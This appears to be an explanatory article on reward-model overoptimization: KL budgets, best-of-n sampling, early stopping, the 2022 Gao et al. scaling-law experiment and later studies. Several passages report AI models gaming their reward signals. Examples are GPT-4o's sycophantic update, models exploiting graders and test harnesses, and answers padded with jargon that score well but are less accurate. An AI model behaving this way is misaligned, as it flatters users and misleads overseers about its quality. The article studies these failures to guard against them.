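# Matching optimization pressure to signal reliability: KL budgets, best-of-n sample counts and early stopping

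## Proxy scores, optimization pressure and why trust depends on both

Matching optimization pressure to signal reliability means deciding how hard to push an AI model toward high scores based on how far those scores can be trusted. The qualities developers care about, such as whether an answer is helpful or correct, are slow and expensive for people to judge. Developers therefore build a cheaper proxy that scores answers, then select or train for high scores. This usually works well for a while, but under enough pressure the process can start to favour bad answers that score well.

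The developers of a question-answering chatbot can show people pairs of answers, ask which one is better, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the choice. The reward model can then rate any new answer, and its rating is the *proxy score*, the number available for an optimizer to maximize. The *true quality* is what the rating should measure, here how good the answer really is. Experimenters often use a larger "gold" reward model or an answer key as a stand-in for true quality. The *reference model* is the chatbot before any optimization against the proxy score. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly selection or training favors high proxy scores.

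A public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, so the case is only suggestive, but it is still useful because the offline evaluations and small user trials before release had both looked good.

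The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In work on language models, the usual term is *overoptimization*, which means that true quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, as measured by a sound metric. An overoptimized model earns higher scores on both old and new prompts, but the metric itself is flawed. Scoring new prompts with the same reward model will therefore not expose the problem.

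### Three controls

Developers have three main ways to set optimization pressure. The simplest is the number of samples in *best-of-n*. The developer draws n outputs for the same prompt from the reference model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest proxy score. This requires no training, and n = 1 is the same as using the reference model unchanged. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes using best-of-n with WebGPT, an early model that browsed the web to answer questions. Picking the best of 64 answers beat the version that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, but every question took 64 answers' worth of computing.

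Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer can limit how far the model moves from the reference model, either by penalizing the distance (a KL penalty) or by capping it (a KL budget). The developer can also stop training after any step.

### Measuring the pressure

Penalties and budgets both need a measure of distance, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For any output, the density ratio is how many times likelier that output is under the optimized model than under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that the optimized model produces:

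KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

Here p(y) is the probability of output y under the optimized model, q(y) is its probability under the reference model, and the sum runs over all possible outputs for one prompt. Researchers then average over prompts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and identical models are zero nats apart.

OpenAI illustrates the scale of KL divergence with a sampling example. If someone samples from the reference model until an output falls in a chosen set, and keeps that output, the KL divergence of this procedure is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. One nat therefore corresponds to keeping 37% of what the reference model would produce, and 10 nats to keeping about one output in 22,000.

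For best-of-n there is a formula. Rank all of the reference model's outputs by proxy score and give each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A single draw lands anywhere on that scale with equal probability. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also its density ratio. The logarithm is log n + (n−1)·log u, and the average of log u for the highest of n draws is −1/n. This gives

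KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n−1)/n

which comes to about 0.6 nats at n = 4, 1.8 at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. By this measure pressure grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 costs sixty times the computing and adds about four nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, although many papers had treated it as exact. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so the gap is small when every output is unlikely. The formula can be badly off for a model that answers with a single letter. For long chatbot answers,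 where even the most likely text might have a one-in-a-million chance, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats.

In reinforcement learning, the developer has to estimate the KL divergence because they cannot sum over every possible text. In the usual method, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, the developer samples answers from the model in training, computes the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) under both that model and the reference model, and adds up the differences.

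A KL penalty puts this quantity into the training objective, which becomes the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence. The ideal solution has a simple form:

p(y) ∝ q(y) · exp( score(y) / β )

Each output's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy score, and β sets how much each point counts. At β = 1, one extra point makes an output 2.7 times as likely relative to other outputs. At β = 0.1, the same point makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

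A KL budget sets the allowed distance from the reference model directly, whereas a penalty with a fixed β can let runs end at very different distances, depending on the reward model and the length of the run. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write the problem as finding the highest average proxy score among models whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most K. The first team to apply the method to language models used a penalty to enforce a budget. As Lambert recounts, they chose a target KL divergence and used a controller that raised β when the model was too far from the reference and lowered it when the model was too close. The controller changed β by at most 2% per step. Runs with different random seeds then ended at the same distance, which made them comparable.

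A KL budget that suits one training method, say 10 nats, is a poor guide to how many samples to draw in best-of-n, because the same KL divergence can have different effects under different methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the first experiment to chart the rise and fall of true quality in detail, found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve outputs and to degrade them. Some changes to a model, such as a new preference among synonyms, increase KL divergence without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal for very few nats.

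### Stopping time, and what developers do now

The length of a training run matters even when the measured KL divergence is tiny. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studied a model trained with reinforcement learning on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% (from 42 right answers to 28). That test was small, but the full run of 476 steps also showed a decline. On 320 held-out questions, the trained model's accuracy was 43 percentage points below its starting point, and its answers had more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was below 0.01, so even a seemingly strict cap would not have stopped the run in time. Stopping at step 15 would have avoided most of the damage.

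Stopping time has become more important because many developers have dropped the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on the Chinese model of the same name, says the penalty was removed from reasoning training to speed up improvement. Lambert lists the Kimi models among others that train without one. He reports that in his own team's recipe for terminal agents, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version had none. He attributes the trend to the fact that much of today's training uses verifiable rewards, such as a program that checks the final answer, which are much less prone to overoptimization than a learned reward model. They are not immune, however, and in *Lecture 9* Lambert points to models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

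Practice also differs between the stages of a single recipe. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published method for training a language model after pretraining, puts the stage that uses a learned reward model last to minimize how long the model optimizes against a reward it can game. In an earlier stage, where another language model grades answers to search questions somewhat inconsistently, the recipe keeps a very small penalty (β = 0.001). Without the penalty, entropy, a measure of the randomness of the model's choices, drifted from 0.72 to 1.12. With it, entropy reached 0.94 and performance on held-out questions also rose.

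### Why accuracy on ordinary outputs is not enough

The usual evidence for a reward model is its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it prefers the answer that people preferred. These pairs generally come from a model that has not yet been optimized against the reward model. The central claim is that accuracy on them is weak evidence about the outputs that optimization selects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that good prediction on the distribution that supplied the training pairs does not guarantee good behaviour on the different distribution that the optimized model generates. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained on it, but reward models with similar accuracy could give different results.

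A small calculation makes the claim concrete. Suppose 20% of a reference model's outputs are good. The reward model places every good output above almost every bad one. The exception is a fraction f of outputs that are bad and that it rates above everything else; they might be long, confident and wrong. Best-of-n then returns a good output only if the n draws include at least one good output and none of the falsely top-rated ones. The chance of drawing no falsely top-rated output is (1−f)ⁿ. From this one subtracts the chance that all n draws are bad in the ordinary way, (0.8−f)ⁿ:

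P(success) = (1−f)ⁿ − (0.8−f)ⁿ

The accuracy column below is the share of pairs, one good output and one bad, that the reward model puts in the right order.

| Falsely top-rated outputs (f) | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Best n | Success at best n | Success at n = 256 | Worse than a single draw from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.5% | 5 | 42% | about 0% | n = 16 |
| 1% | 98.75% | 14 | 83% | 8% | n = 161 |
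| 0.1% | 99.875% | 24 | 97% | 77% | n = 1,609 |

In the middle row, the reward model orders 98.75% of pairs correctly, which is excellent by any ordinary standard. With 14 samples, it raises the success rate from 20% to 83%. With 256 samples, a pressure of only 4.5 nats, success falls to about 8%, even though the average proxy score rises throughout. That is less than half the success rate of a single unselected answer.

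An extra sample helps if it is good and all the earlier draws were bad without being falsely top-rated. The chance of that shrinks by about a fifth with every draw. The sample hurts if it is falsely top-rated when the earlier draws had already produced a success, and the chance of that stays close to f. The success rate peaks where the chance of helping drops below the chance of hurting.

This also explains why a much better signal justifies so few extra samples. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% makes the reward model ten times more reliable but raises the best n only from 14 to 24. About ten more samples shrink the benefit of another sample tenfold, and at that point even the rarer error outweighs it. The better signal also raises the success rate at the best n and gives a developer who overshoots about ten times as much room before selection does worse than no selection.

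The position of the errors in the ranking matters as much as their number. A second reward model could have the same 98.75% accuracy but err in the opposite direction, rating 1.25% of the good outputs below everything else. Best-of-n would almost never return those outputs, because it selects only the highest-rated sample. With this reward model, the success rate is about 95% at n = 14 and practically 100% at n = 256, compared with 8% at n = 256 for the first model. Accuracy measured on ordinary pairs can't distinguish the two models. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the first kind of error to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

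Real reward models make errors of many sizes, and the distribution of those errors determines whether true quality peaks at all as optimization pressure rises. Khalaf and colleagues list four possibilities: true quality can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. A developer can't easily tell which applies from a sample of ordinary outputs. If f is 0.1%, a test of 300 such outputs would contain no falsely top-rated output about 74% of the time, yet best-of-256 would return one to the user on about 23% of prompts.

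## The 2022 experiment that measured where true quality peaks

Tests on ordinary outputs can't show where true quality peaks, so it has to be measured at many levels of optimization pressure. This is expensive with human judges, because neighbouring points on the curve differ only slightly and each takes many comparisons to estimate precisely. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided the cost by using a model in place of the human judges. Most later attempts to quantify overoptimization reuse their design, their curves or both.

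### A model in place of human judges

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers defined true quality as this model's rating. They sampled pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions and always marked the answer with the higher gold rating as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons. They held back a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They could easily query the gold model, so they could track true quality throughout.

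The researchers applied optimization pressure with best-of-n and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the model. The KL penalty was zero except in one set of runs designed to study it. To make scores comparable, they shifted the scores so that the reference model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

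One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold score was −0.34. The gold score on this prompt recovered at larger n. Results on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

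### Two curves and their peaks

KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so the researchers plotted scores against its square root, d = √KL. Two formulas fitted the average gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The logarithm is natural, and each optimization method has its own a and b. Broadly, a describes how much true quality each unit of distance adds at first, and b describes how quickly that gain shrinks as distance grows. The authors attribute shortfalls in a to noise in the proxy, and b mostly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data.

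The peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so true quality is highest at

d = a / 2b

and the gain there is a²/4b. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, which gives

d = exp(a/b − 1)

with a gain of b·exp(a/b − 1). Squaring d turns either peak into a KL budget.

If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n (illustrative values), the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. If a better proxy halves b, the peak moves to d = 5, or 25 nats, and reaching it would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. A developer would hit compute limits long before overoptimization became a problem.

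| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | True quality, b = 0.2 | True quality, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 2.16 |

The top of this curve is very flat. In the b = 0.2 column, 100 samples deliver 94% of the gain available at 1,400, and overshooting to 60,000 loses only 7% of it. The decline is much gentler than in the earlier calculation, where the reward model wrongly gave 1% of outputs the top rating and had lost most of its value by n = 256. A developer who trusts the fitted curve has little reason to search for the exact peak, since a much smaller n is nearly as good and takes far less compute.

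The peak for reinforcement learning is more sensitive to a/b than the peak for best-of-n, because it depends on that ratio exponentially. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats. Lowering b to 0.3 moves it to 106 nats, a fivefold increase, whereas the same change would move a best-of-n peak by a factor of only 1.8. A modest error in estimating b can therefore make a reinforcement learning budget badly wrong. The formulas also give the point at which optimization has undone all its gains, which is four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

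### The advance prediction

The researchers found these formulas by trying out candidates, so a close fit to the same data would prove little. For best-of-n, however, they chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve fitted to the earlier data predicted the new gold scores well.

The evidence for the other formula is weaker. The researchers checked that a curve fitted at low KL divergence extended to higher values, but they had already seen the full data when they chose its form. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. The researchers also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which is unfortunate because the proxy score is the only curve developers can always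 see.

Later work has repeatedly found the rise and fall in other settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, extended the study to methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *RePO* (2025) fitted the 2022 formula to win rates judged by GPT-4. It replaced KL divergence with the average margin by which the model in training favoured preferred answers, and the fit was still good. However, a curve with two free coefficients can fit many rise-and-fall shapes, so a good fit is stronger evidence that a peak exists than that the exact formula is right.

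The same pattern appears when a language model grades answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. These results do not test the 2022 formula, because they are reported by training step rather than by KL divergence.

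### What moves the peak

With the data held at 90,000 comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every proxy size, and only *b* fell as size increased. Larger proxies therefore allowed more optimization before true quality peaked, and the peak was higher.

Later experiments have supported this finding. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter story writer with language-model judges of several sizes. They used online DPO, in which the judge picks the better of two new stories and the writer learns from the choice. Among judges that gave a verdict without written reasoning, increasing the judge's size from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the writer's peak from 1,488 to 1,719 on an Elo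 scale, which converts pairwise wins into ratings. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak grader with a strong one on medical questions. With the weak grader, performance on the separate HealthBench test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, performance was still improving when training ended.

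Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimizing against them achieved little. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693, and a proxy trained once on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686. Three more passes over the same comparisons lowered this only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data always helped, but the researchers could not find a clean rule for how a and b depended on the amount of data.

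Aouad and colleagues supplied one in 2026. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and n up to 8,192. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, this rule explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence against faster growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. One smooth curve fit the whole range, with no sign of a threshold near 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues had suspected that part of their own result might be an artefact, because they had expected larger proxies to cross the threshold sooner, as in some of OpenAI's other internal findings, and the larger proxies did not.

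To test the effect of the optimized model's size, the researchers compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one began with better answers and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This was surprising because a more capable model might be expected to find a proxy's flaws sooner.

The later evidence is mixed. In their experiments with the weak grader, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria for which a model had newly begun to get credit and measured how often three stronger judges unanimously rejected that credit. The share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters alike, which fits the 2022 result. Raychev and colleagues found that larger writers peaked earlier when the judges reasoned before giving a verdict. The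 8-billion-parameter writer peaked near step 130, the 4-billion one near step 320, and two smaller ones close to the end of a run of about 460 steps. Under judges that gave only a verdict, larger writers did better.

These findings are compatible if larger models reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps, although in the 2022 runs the larger model moved less from its starting point per step. Either way, a KL budget might carry over from a small model to a large one when a step count does not. A developer who found the best stopping step on a small model could badly overtrain a large one by using the same step.

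### A KL penalty as early stopping

The researchers also varied the KL penalty β, using an optimized model and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A higher β made the KL divergence level off sooner, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same whatever the penalty. Raising the penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping the run earlier.

At the same KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were no higher, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. One possible reason is that a penalized run takes more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and the extra steps go into exploiting the proxy. The result cannot hold for every proxy, because if the proxy were nearly identical to the gold model, a higher proxy score would mean a higher gold score too.

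The authors warned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings, and later work has challenged it more than any other part of the experiment. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It compares models of three sizes trained with and without a penalty, using early stopping in both cases. If a penalty worked only as a form of early stopping, adding one should have made no difference.

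| Model size | Win rate, no penalty | Win rate, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% |

GPT-4.1 Nano served as the gold model, both supplying the preferences used to train the reward models and judging these win rates against reference answers. The penalty helped at every size. The training algorithm may explain some of the disagreement with the 2022 results. PPO already restrains each update, and Gao and colleagues noted that this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons they did not understand. Ackermann and colleagues used a simpler algorithm without that restraint, so adding a penalty could make more difference.

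A penalty can also stop a model too early. Raychev and colleagues varied β, which also ties the model to its reference in online DPO, between 0.1 and 0.002. The weakest setting gave the best results, with peak gold ratings rising from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. This is what the early-stopping account predicts for runs that end before the peak, when moving further from the reference would still improve the model.

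### Retraining the proxy between rounds

A developer can also collect new comparisons on the optimized model's outputs, train a new proxy and continue. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. They assumed that a and b stay constant and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds then gives

R = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

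so retraining adds b·d·log k to true quality. The formula implies diminishing returns. A second round adds 0.69·b·d, and a fourth adds only 0.29·b·d.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and turned negative. Later rounds held up much better, though for most methods the improvement faded after three rounds. The best method pooled all the comparisons collected so far and restarted each round from the original model, so the distances did not add up as the formula assumes. Continuing from the previous round's model, which is closer to the formula, worked worst, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This was not quite a fair test, because every round ran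 at full length and the model had already passed its peak before the proxy was replaced. Fresh comparisons evidently do not repair a model that has already been overoptimized, so each round still needs its own limit.

### Why KL divergence does not compare optimizers

KL divergence gave orderly curves and consistent peaks for a single optimization method, but Gao and colleagues rejected it as a way to compare methods. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the last one, and without a penalty KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning used about ten times more KL divergence than best-of-n in this experiment. A KL divergence of ten nats is therefore extreme for best-of-n but can occur early in a reinforcement learning run.

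Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike, though not identical, when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it later reached a higher gold peak. The proxy score is therefore a somewhat better scale than KL divergence for comparing optimization pressure between the two methods, though not a dependable one.

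More recent experiments extend the objection to different forms of reinforcement learning. Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the penalty's reference model with the current model, so that the penalty stopped pulling toward the original. On a summarization task with a gold model, no fixed penalty weight matched this method's gold scores, even when they plotted both against distance from the original model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a method that keeps the model within the region covered by the reward model's training data. With this method, gold scores kept improving at KL distances where they had already begun to decline under an ordinary penalty. A KL budget measures only how far a model moves, but gold scores also depend on where it moves.

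Even the best-of-n axis is less exact than it looks. The researchers took the formula for its KL divergence as exact, but later theory such as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats it as an upper bound. This affects any attempt to convert the peak into a KL budget for another method, but not the number of samples at which the peak occurs, because the researchers set n directly.

### What a gold model cannot stand in for

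Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup measures only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model. Its main limitation is that it can't detect the further mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people actually want. The riddle about holes and water is an example. At 30,000 samples the proxy chose an answer about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, slightly above the 0.48 it gave to "A sponge", so true quality had improved by the experiment's definition.

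Related models may also share mistakes. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model, the proxies and the optimized models all came from the GPT-3 family, and the authors named correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not transfer. When the proxy and gold model make the same error, exploiting it raises both scores and looks like progress. A budget taken from a gold curve is therefore more likely to be too generous than too strict. Lambert describes an alternative used at Anthropic, where researchers split human preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimized against one and evaluated with the other. This avoids synthetic labels, but both models still learn any biases common to the whole dataset.

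The labels in the 2022 experiment were also unusually clean, since the answer with the higher gold score was always marked as the better one. This matters less, because when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that flipped about a third of their labels, the peak still followed nearly the same growth rule.

A larger worry is that a gold model is also a learned judge, and optimization moves outputs away from its training data. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on votes for Reddit stories, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes on stories by human writers. In one run, 94% of the outputs at the gold-rated peak began with the same line, which few readers would consider the best creative writing. The team also had a different, larger model compare a sample of peak stories from two kinds of judge. Stories from the kind that the gold model had clearly favoured won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

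Stronger judges do not remove the problem if they apply the wrong standard. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a panel of frontier models given the training rubrics preferred the trained model to the original, but frontier judges without the rubrics preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less factually accurate, less concise and less relevant.

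## How the distribution of errors decides whether there is a peak

The fitted curves from the 2022 experiment show that true quality rose and then fell, but not why. The cause is the proxy error, the difference between proxy score and true quality, though you can't tell much from its size alone. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. Its scores may all be far off, but they rank answers in the same order as true quality, so best-of-n picks the same answer as it would using true quality. Errors do harm when they differ between outputs and give worse outputs the highest scores.

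### Normal errors

The simplest model treats the proxy score U as the sum of true quality V and an error X:

U = V + X

Suppose that V and X are independent across the reference model's answers to a prompt, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. To find the expected quality of an answer with a given score, split V into a multiple of the score, k·U, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score. This requires k = Cov(V, U) / Var(U), which here is quality's share of the total variance. For jointly normal variables, being uncorrelated also means being independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. That leaves

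E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Expected quality is a fixed share of the proxy score. It always disappoints, because the share is below one, but it never falls as the score rises. If both variances are 1, the share is half:

| Samples (n) | Proxy score of the chosen answer | Its true quality | True quality with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
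| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The error removes 29% of the possible gain at every n, so stopping early would never help. For comparison, Aouad and colleagues proved that when quality is normal with variance 1, no method that stays within K nats can gain more than √(2K), which is 3.44 for the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000. The normal model therefore accounts for the early part of the 2022 curves, where quality grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence, but it cannot produce the decline.

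Expected quality remains a linear function of the proxy score when quality and error are correlated, as long as the two are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) worked out this case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. The slope, which is quality's share of each extra point of proxy score, becomes (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c), where c is the covariance of quality and error. They assumed that quality varies more than the error does, which keeps the slope positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. For example, with Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy score lowers expected quality by a quarter of a point, so selection does harm from the second sample on.

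### When extreme errors are common

A peak becomes possible when large errors are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. If a developer keeps only answers that score above some threshold, an answer of quality 1 can pass with an error one point smaller than an answer of quality 0 needs. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the better answer is 7 times as likely to pass a threshold of 2, 110 times as likely to pass 5, and about 15,000 times as likely to pass 10. If errors are exponential with an average of 1, it is 2.7 times as likely to pass at all three thresholds. If errors follow a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, the ratio falls from 8 to 2 to 1.4, because both answers need a very large error to pass a high threshold and one point of quality hardly matters.

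In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished two forms of Goodhart's law. In the *weak* form, proxy score and quality become uncorrelated among the top-scoring outputs, and further optimization is useless. In the *strong* form, the correlation turns negative and further optimization is harmful. They proved that exponential errors can produce the weak form and that power-law errors can produce the strong form.

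The table below gives results for their set-up, in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is independent of the error. All three kinds of error have a standard deviation of 0.149, so the proxy score's correlation with quality is 0.89 in every column. Without selection, average quality is 0.5.

| Outputs kept | Quality, normal errors | Quality, exponential errors | Quality, power-law errors |
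|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 0.001% | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Under mild selection, the power-law proxy (chance of an error above x proportional to x^−2.5) does slightly better than the other two, because most of its errors are small and a few huge ones account for much of the variance. A developer who compared the proxies on the top tenth of outputs would therefore choose the one that fails worst under stronger selection.

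The negative correlation arises because power-law errors tend to exceed a higher cutoff by a larger margin. In this example, errors above x average 1.67x, so the average margin is 0.67x. A poor answer needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, so when it does pass, it tends to score further above the threshold. Among the answers that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have the highest scores.

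El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw from this the rule of thumb that it may be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of outputs than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the ordinary correlation between proxy and quality. That share is about half at ρ = 0.9 and 14% at ρ = 0.99. The table shows that correlation alone does not determine where quality peaks. At a correlation of 0.89, the rule's limit is the top 52%, but quality keeps improving until about the top 10% under power-law errors and never stops improving under normal errors. The tail of quality matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when quality has a heavier power-law tail than the error, the proxy becomes more reliable at the top. In one case where the error had the heavier tail, selection became harmful only at about one output in four million.

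Majka and El-Mhamdi redefined "strong" and "weak" a year later. In their usage, "strong" means that quality falls to its minimum, and "weak" means that it stays below some level short of its maximum, which would make the power-law column above a weak case. They call the normal case "benign" because quality keeps rising even though the correlation among top scorers shrinks toward zero there too. A low correlation among top scorers therefore doesn't prove that quality has passed a peak.

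### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty need not keep a model away from extreme errors. If the reference model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit, however small, some model reaches the target within the limit. If true quality is light-tailed, its average under such models approaches a value no higher than the reference model's.

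1. Choose a very high score t and take every output that scores above it. Under the reference model these outputs have a tiny total probability, q.
2. Raise their total probability to c/t, where c is the desired gain in average score. Multiply each of them by the same factor, and scale all other outputs down slightly to make room.
3. A share c/t of outputs now scores at least t, which adds about c or more to the average proxy score.
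4. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log[(c/t)/q].
5. Increase t. The gain stays at c or above, while the cost depends on how quickly log(1/q) grows.

With heavy tails, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence needed for a given gain approaches zero as t increases. Here is that divergence, in nats, for a gain of c = 10 points with the same power law as before (q = 1/t³), exponential scores with a mean of 1, and normal scores with a standard deviation of 1.

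| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t after the change | Power law | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10 | 500,000 |

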